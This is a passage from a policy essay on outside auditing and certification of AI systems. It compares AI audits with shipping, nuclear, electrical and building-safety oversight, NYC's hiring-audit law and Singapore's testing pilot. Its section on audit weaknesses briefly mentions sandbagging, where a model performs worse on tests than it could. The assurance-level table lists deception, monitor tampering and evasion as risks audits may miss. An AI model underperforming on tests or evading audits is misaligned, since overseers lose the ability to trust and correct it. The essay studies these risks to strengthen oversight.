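The EU left the inspections with the societies but created the European Maritime Safety Agency, which inspects the societies' offices and visits ships they have classed. Under rules adopted in 2009, the European Commission must reassess each society it recognises at least every two years, and can fine it or withdraw its recognition. When a ship changes society, the old one must hand over its full history, and the new one can't issue certificates until the owner has completed any overdue inspections. This makes it much harder for an owner to avoid a repair by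 switching societies. A similar rule would suit AI. A verifier taking over Lantern could be required to obtain the previous verifier's file, including any failed tests.

European and Canadian officials check the work of classification societies by inspecting foreign ships that call at their ports. They detain dangerous ships, record whether the classification society was to blame, and publish each society's results. These inspectors work for countries that would suffer from a wreck, and the shipowner can't choose them.

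Large oil spills from tankers fell from about eight a year in the 1990s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to the tanker owners' pollution federation, ITOPF. Supervision of the societies can't explain all of the decline, because governments also phased out single-hull tankers over the same period.

### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

The American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit funded by plant operators, in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants. The team spends days watching people work, then gives the plant a rating. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but discusses them with the operators' chief executives, so the one responsible for a badly run plant has to face the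 others.

The nuclear industry mostly wasn't lenient, even though it was judging itself. Joseph Rees explained why in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so each operator had a strong interest in making sure the others were competent.

Insurance adds to this interest. If an accident at any American plant causes damage beyond that plant's own liability cover, the law requires the owner of every reactor in the country to contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. The operators also own a mutual company that insures their plants and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so a bad rating costs an operator money even if there is no accident.

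INPO also has a powerful regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at every plant and can shut one down. In Rees's account, INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The company running the plant replaced its leaders only after the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and closed the plant in 1987. Peer pressure worked much better once the company had seen the commission do this.

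The two layers together can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid to a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the commission had caught the damage in the years it took to develop.

Other industries have struggled to copy INPO. After the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill, a presidential commission recommended in 2011 that offshore drillers create a similar body. The commission warned that oil companies compete more directly than electric utilities, and said the body should be independent of the industry's lobby group. The industry then set up its safety centre inside that lobby group.

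Frontier AI developers may share some of the nuclear operators' exposure to each other's failures, since a disaster caused by one model could bring restrictions on all of them. But they compete fiercely, have no common insurance fund, and face no regulator that knows their systems as well as the nuclear commission knows reactors. Clinical AI companies have even less in common with nuclear operators, because if Lantern misses a patient in Kansas, the makers of other sepsis alarms lose nothing and may gain a customer.

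### Electrical goods

The American system for electrical goods looks much like what CHAI hoped to build. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires many kinds of electrical equipment used at work to be approved by independent laboratories. Its rules once named only two, UL and Factory Mutual. Since 1988 OSHA has run a programme that recognises any laboratory meeting its conditions, and there are now about 20. UL, long a non-profit, now sells its testing through a publicly listed company.

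The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory. OSHA recognises each laboratory only for particular test standards, audits its work, and requires it to be independent of the manufacturers and users of the products it tests. A laboratory that approves a lamp or a power tool must also keep inspecting the factory, so that the manufacturer can't submit a good sample and then switch to cheaper parts. Inspectors often arrive unannounced, and visits like these might have exposed PIP's use of industrial silicone.

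Electrical testing is also easier than most. The standards limit things like heat and leakage current, which two competent laboratories will measure in much the same way. Experts revise the standards from time to time, but the underlying physics doesn't change. A lamp that is safe in a laboratory will usually be safe in a rural hospital too. If it isn't, it may burn or shock somebody, and an investigator can often trace the fault.

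It is less certain how much the outside laboratories add. In Europe, manufacturers of most ordinary electrical goods declare their own compliance, and public authorities check products already on sale. OSHA considered accepting such declarations and decided against it in 2010. The two systems would be hard to compare fairly because wiring, voltages and accident records differ between countries.

Software lacks several of these advantages. A developer can update Lantern overnight at every hospital that uses it, so the equivalent of a factory visit would be a check at those hospitals.

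### Grenfell Tower

A fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, killed 72 people in June 2017. Flames spread up the outside of the building through cladding panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry found dishonesty among the companies that made the cladding and insulation, and serious failures at almost every level of oversight.

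The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a government laboratory until 1997, tested how walls behaved in fires. In February 2014 a wall containing insulation made by Celotex failed its test. Celotex added fire-resistant boards near the temperature sensors for the next test, in May, and the wall passed. BRE's report did not mention the boards. The Grenfell Tower inquiry concluded that BRE had been complicit, and criticised its wider fire testing for unprofessional conduct and a lack of scientific rigour.

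These tests covered a complete wall, so a pass applied only to that combination of materials. Another insulation maker, Kingspan, used a successful test from 2005 to sell its product for tall buildings with quite different walls, and kept using it after changing the product. Similarly, a hospital could easily rely on a certificate for Lantern in conditions that differ from those tested, or after Lantern has changed.

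The British Board of Agrément certified building products, including the panels used on Grenfell Tower. Arconic, which made the panels, did not disclose test results showing that they performed very badly when folded into the shape later used on the tower. The inquiry found that the board had failed to manage the conflict between attracting customers and judging their products rigorously. The board had relied heavily on what manufacturers chose to tell it.

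UKAS, which accredited these bodies, should have been the safeguard. The inquiry found that UKAS's assessments lacked rigour and that it depended too much on the candour of the organisations it assessed. The accreditor had therefore trusted a certifier that had itself trusted the manufacturer. Britain now relies on UKAS to accredit the firms that certify AI management systems.

The government could not correct the assessors because it had neglected its own expertise. Its fire safety guidance did not make clear which materials were acceptable on tall buildings, and the relatively junior official responsible for it had too little supervision. The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator whose duties would include testing and certifying products. In February 2025 the government agreed to create the regulator but declined to have it test and certify products, arguing that a body that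 both certified products and policed the certificates would have its own conflict of interest.

### Conditions for delegating safely

How well these checks have worked has depended surprisingly little on who did them. Nuclear operators inspect each other fairly strictly, while nominally independent bodies approved the materials used at Grenfell Tower. Five other conditions seem to matter more. The evidence for them comes from case histories, so it is weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat experiment. Nobody can say how far one condition makes up for the lack of another.

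| Condition | Where it helped | Where its absence did harm | Does it hold for clinical AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear standard | Electrical goods: measurable limits on heat and current | Grenfell: confusing guidance on cladding | **Partly.** Hospitals can count missed cases and false alarms, but experts define sepsis differently, and AI-written notes are harder to score |
| Visible failures | Aviation: investigators examine every airliner crash | Grenfell: dangerous walls looked like safe ones until a fire | **Mostly no.** Staff may blame the disease when an alarm stays silent |
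| Backchecks | Shipping: port officials reinspect ships and publish each society's results | 737 MAX: the FAA made no independent assessment of Boeing's work on MCAS | **Rarely.** The FDA rechecks outside reviewers' recommendations on devices, but nobody routinely repeats hospitals' own tests |
| An expert regulator | Nuclear power: government inspectors work at every plant | 737 MAX: 24 engineers oversaw a unit of about 1,500 people | **Partly.** The FDA has expertise in devices, but much record-based software falls outside its remit |
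| An assessor with a stake in safety | Nuclear power: every operator pays for a serious accident | Grenfell: certifiers depended on manufacturers' fees | **Only for hospitals.** They answer for their own patients, while a private certifier usually loses little when a tool fails |

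## What audits of AI systems have shown so far

AI has no comparable decades-long record of inspections. The oldest law that requires companies to hire outside auditors for AI is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, few have published an audit, and many of the published audits are of little use for judging whether the software is biased.

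### New York City's hiring law

An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor compares how the tool treats people of different sexes and races. The main measure, the impact ratio, is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 90 of 300 men (30%) and 48 of 200 women (24%), the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

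For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants in autumn 2023. They searched as a keen job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

The sample was mainly employers that hire Cornell University students, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies. More importantly, a missing audit doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two employers use the same software, only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its own decisions. Wright and colleagues call this "null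 compliance", because outsiders can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that the law doesn't cover.

Employers used this freedom. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law* reports that several companies shelved audits after the city settled its definition in April 2023, reasoning that people were sufficiently involved in their decisions.

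A similar law for hospitals would have the same loophole. If it covered only sepsis alarms that outweigh a nurse's judgement, almost every hospital could claim to be exempt by saying that its nurses make the decision. From 2028, Illinois will require audits of frontier developers above a certain annual revenue, which is much harder to dispute than whether a tool outweighs human judgement.

Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. A low impact ratio can become evidence in a discrimination case, which may cost far more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many, perhaps most, tools on the market would fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. This is what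 we would expect if employers withheld the worst audits, though it doesn't prove that they did.

### What the published audits measured

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits in 44 reports published up to early November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count because an audit can contain 20 or more ratios. The ratios are harder to interpret.

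In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the calculations left those people out. Suppose a tool advances 50% of white applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.9, and another 50 applicants didn't state their race. If all 50 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true rate for Black applicants would be 30% (45 of 150) and the ratio would be 0.6. If all 50 were Black and the tool advanced them, the ratio would be about 1.27.

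Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing. Under the most extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That share fell to 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as the others. Even 28% is high enough to make a reported pass unreliable.

The law allows invented test data when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In some cases a random-number generator had produced the applicants' scores, so the audit could not show how the tool treats people. The law also lets auditors pool records from several employers that use the same software. An employer can therefore publish an audit that contains little or none of its own data, much as a rural hospital might rely on a test done in Boston.

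Most of these practices broke no rules. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The thoroughness of an audit therefore depended on the auditor, and one who did very little could still comply.

The city did not make up for this by checking the audits carefully. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, although applicants have little chance of knowing that a tool should have had an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. The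 department had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller identified at least 17 possible cases in the same audits.

The comptroller had in effect done a backcheck on the supervisor, which did badly. The department agreed to most of the recommendations. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale told its clients in *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect tougher enforcement, because the department has more money and staff, a new research division and a commissioner interested in algorithmic decisions. Those resources should help it catch bad audits, but they will help less with employers that say the law doesn't cover them, unless the department investigates how those employers really make decisions.

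### Singapore's trial of outside testing

New York's auditors mostly calculated ratios from records, whereas in a Singapore trial, outside firms tested AI applications directly. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's media and technology authority, launched the trial in February 2025. It matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. TechNode Global reports that the participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and that the applications came from 10 industries.

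Each application had to be in use or being prepared for use, and the tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed it. Testers had to examine the whole application, including its connections to other data and systems, not only the language model inside it.

The consulting company SoftServe tested a tool that Changi General Hospital had built to summarise reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples and make recommendations based on American guidelines. According to AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025), the risks were that summaries might be inaccurate and that recommendations might be unsafe or depart from the guidelines. These risks need separate tests, because the tool could report the size of a polyp correctly and still tell the patient to come back in ten years instead of three.

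Context and complexity were the hardest parts of testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) notes that a clinical tool has less room for error than a customer-service chatbot, and that every connection to another system is one more thing that can fail. Testers therefore need to find out what would count as a serious mistake in a particular setting before they reuse a standard set of questions. An article from EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. For Changi's tool, that presumably means paying doctors to read summaries.

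The AI Verify Foundation has used the lessons in a voluntary starter kit. According to the foundation's *What's next?*, the kit covers invented information, undesirable content, data leaks and attacks by hostile users. A summary that leaves out a polyp may not count as invented information, depending on the tester's definition, but it could be the most dangerous error.

The trial is good evidence that outside firms can test a hospital's generative AI, at least when the hospital agrees to it, as the organisations in the trial had. However, the foundation already believed that generative AI would bring large benefits if organisations adopted it widely. New York's experience suggests that testing would be harder if companies were unwilling.

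### A prototype from Carnegie Mellon

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to give assessors a standard procedure. The researchers, at Carnegie Mellon University, produced four instruments:

- a chart of who is responsible for what at each stage of an AI system's life, from the original idea to monitoring
- interview questions for everyone involved, including users and the people affected
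- a scoring guide that rates each part of the work as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading, with separate ratings for the process and its outcome
- a template for the final report, whose lowest grade means that the assessor had too little access to judge.

They applied these to a tool for labelling business documents, which a large company had already abandoned, and a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance, which was still in testing. They interviewed 11 people who had worked on or used the systems, then asked six experts in auditing and governance what they thought of the method.

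The interviews did uncover problems. Managers had pushed for the document tool partly to show that the company was doing something with AI, and one of the tool's designers said the team had built something "no one was asking for". A user of the housing tool had no way to find out how it affected people. Interviews like these might also catch Lantern's fault at the rural hospital, because a nurse could mention that vital signs were entered late.

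But the researchers didn't examine the systems' data or performance. With so little evidence, an assessor using their template might have to give the lowest grade. They also refined the method on the first system, tested it themselves and found some of the experts through their own contacts. They describe the evidence as exploratory and say it doesn't establish whether the method improves AI systems. PwC, which sells audits, sponsors the centre that helped fund the work.

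One of the experts said they could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams know the business better. That is one person's opinion, but it fits CHAI's difficulty finding customers for its laboratories.

### How much confidence an audit can give

Readers of an audit need to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits of frontier developers. A higher level means the auditor has better grounds for the conclusion, not that the company is safer. An auditor could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are terrible.

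| Level | Access | Time and rough cost | What the audit could establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries to several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety policies | Abilities that take skill to bring out; hidden systems; deliberate deception |
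| 2 | Some access to the model's inner workings, internal records and staff | Months; $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good test results | Faults in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Full access to every model, and authority to examine any decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large training runs that the company hadn't disclosed | Tampering with the monitoring equipment; collusion |
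| 4 | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all frontier developers and, soon, the second level for the leading ones. They thought the third might be possible in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if investment began quickly, but they were unsure. The cost figures are also rough estimates. They could only predict what audits at the two highest levels could detect, because nobody had yet carried one out.

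The few examples they had were at the bottom of the scale. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. Outsiders had also reviewed OpenAI's safety work on gpt-oss, a model it released for others to run themselves, and OpenAI and Anthropic had tested each other's models. The two companies brought plenty of expertise to those tests, but as direct competitors they were hardly disinterested. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators of frontier AI still had only the access of an ordinary user.

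The access METR's team has had at Anthropic since October 2026 is closer to level 2. Whether the resulting assessments reach that level will depend on how much the team checks for itself instead of accepting what Anthropic's staff say.

### Problems that any assessor would face

A test can follow the rules exactly and still measure the wrong thing. For tools that score applicants, New York City's law requires auditors to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and they are 130 men and 70 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.54. Gerchick and colleagues found that employers do set different cut-offs, and that the required measures don't represent how they use the tools. Because the problem is in the city's rule, civil servants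 applying it would have got the same result as private auditors.

Tests of frontier models have similar weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues list poor questions, answers that have leaked into training data, and benchmarks that don't measure the ability they are supposed to. The results of trying to provoke dangerous behaviour depend on the testers' skill. Auditors must also consider sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. A government laboratory using the same benchmarks would have these problems too.

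General-purpose models are especially hard to certify because people can use them for almost anything. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000, a tester who tries 1,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). The tester would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance. If the public then has ten million conversations with the model, about 1,000 of them will include dangerous advice. These figures assume that the tester recognises the bad advice and asks about the same subjects as the public does.

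Testing a single application for a stated use, as in Singapore, is much more manageable. Changi's tool reads two kinds of report, and a doctor can say what a good summary contains. One of the experts Kim and colleagues consulted thought their method was less suitable for general-purpose AI, presumably for this reason. Testing only the model isn't enough, because a harmless model can become dangerous once a developer connects it to tools that let it act. Government assessors may know more about particular threats, such as weapons, but they can't test every use either.

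AI systems can also change after an audit. Even without changing the model, a developer can alter a system's behaviour by changing its instructions, its filters or the tools it can use. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. New York's yearly audits don't deal with this well. Some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 ones, and without version numbers Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether the tools had changed between audits.

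Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding so that it lapses when something important changes. For Lantern, obvious triggers would be a new software version or a hospital's decision to move the alert threshold. Any assessor needs such a rule, and someone has to tell the assessor about the change. A government can require this by law, but a private firm has to get it into the contract.

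### Where public powers help

Lack of access weakens private assessors most. In New York, most employers rent their hiring software from a vendor, and the auditors they hire typically can't inspect the vendor's model or training data. A frontier developer may show an auditor its safest public product while running a riskier version internally. Private auditors usually can't demand access in either case, but a legislature can give public or private assessors a right to it.

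Wright and colleagues note that New York City can regulate employers within its borders but not software companies based elsewhere. Access to the inside of a model is useful only to people who can understand it. Level 3 would give auditors full access to every model, but it also requires extensive research into how those models work, which is one reason it wasn't ready in January 2026.

Governments, audit firms and developers all recruit from the same small group of experts, so the shortage affects all of them. Money is a lesser obstacle for frontier developers. A $1 million audit would cost a developer with $500 million in annual revenue 0.2% of that revenue, but it could bankrupt a start-up whose only product is a sepsis alarm.

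A government's experts can help only if officials consult them. The comptroller found that New York's consumer department had judged possible violations without consulting the city's technology office.
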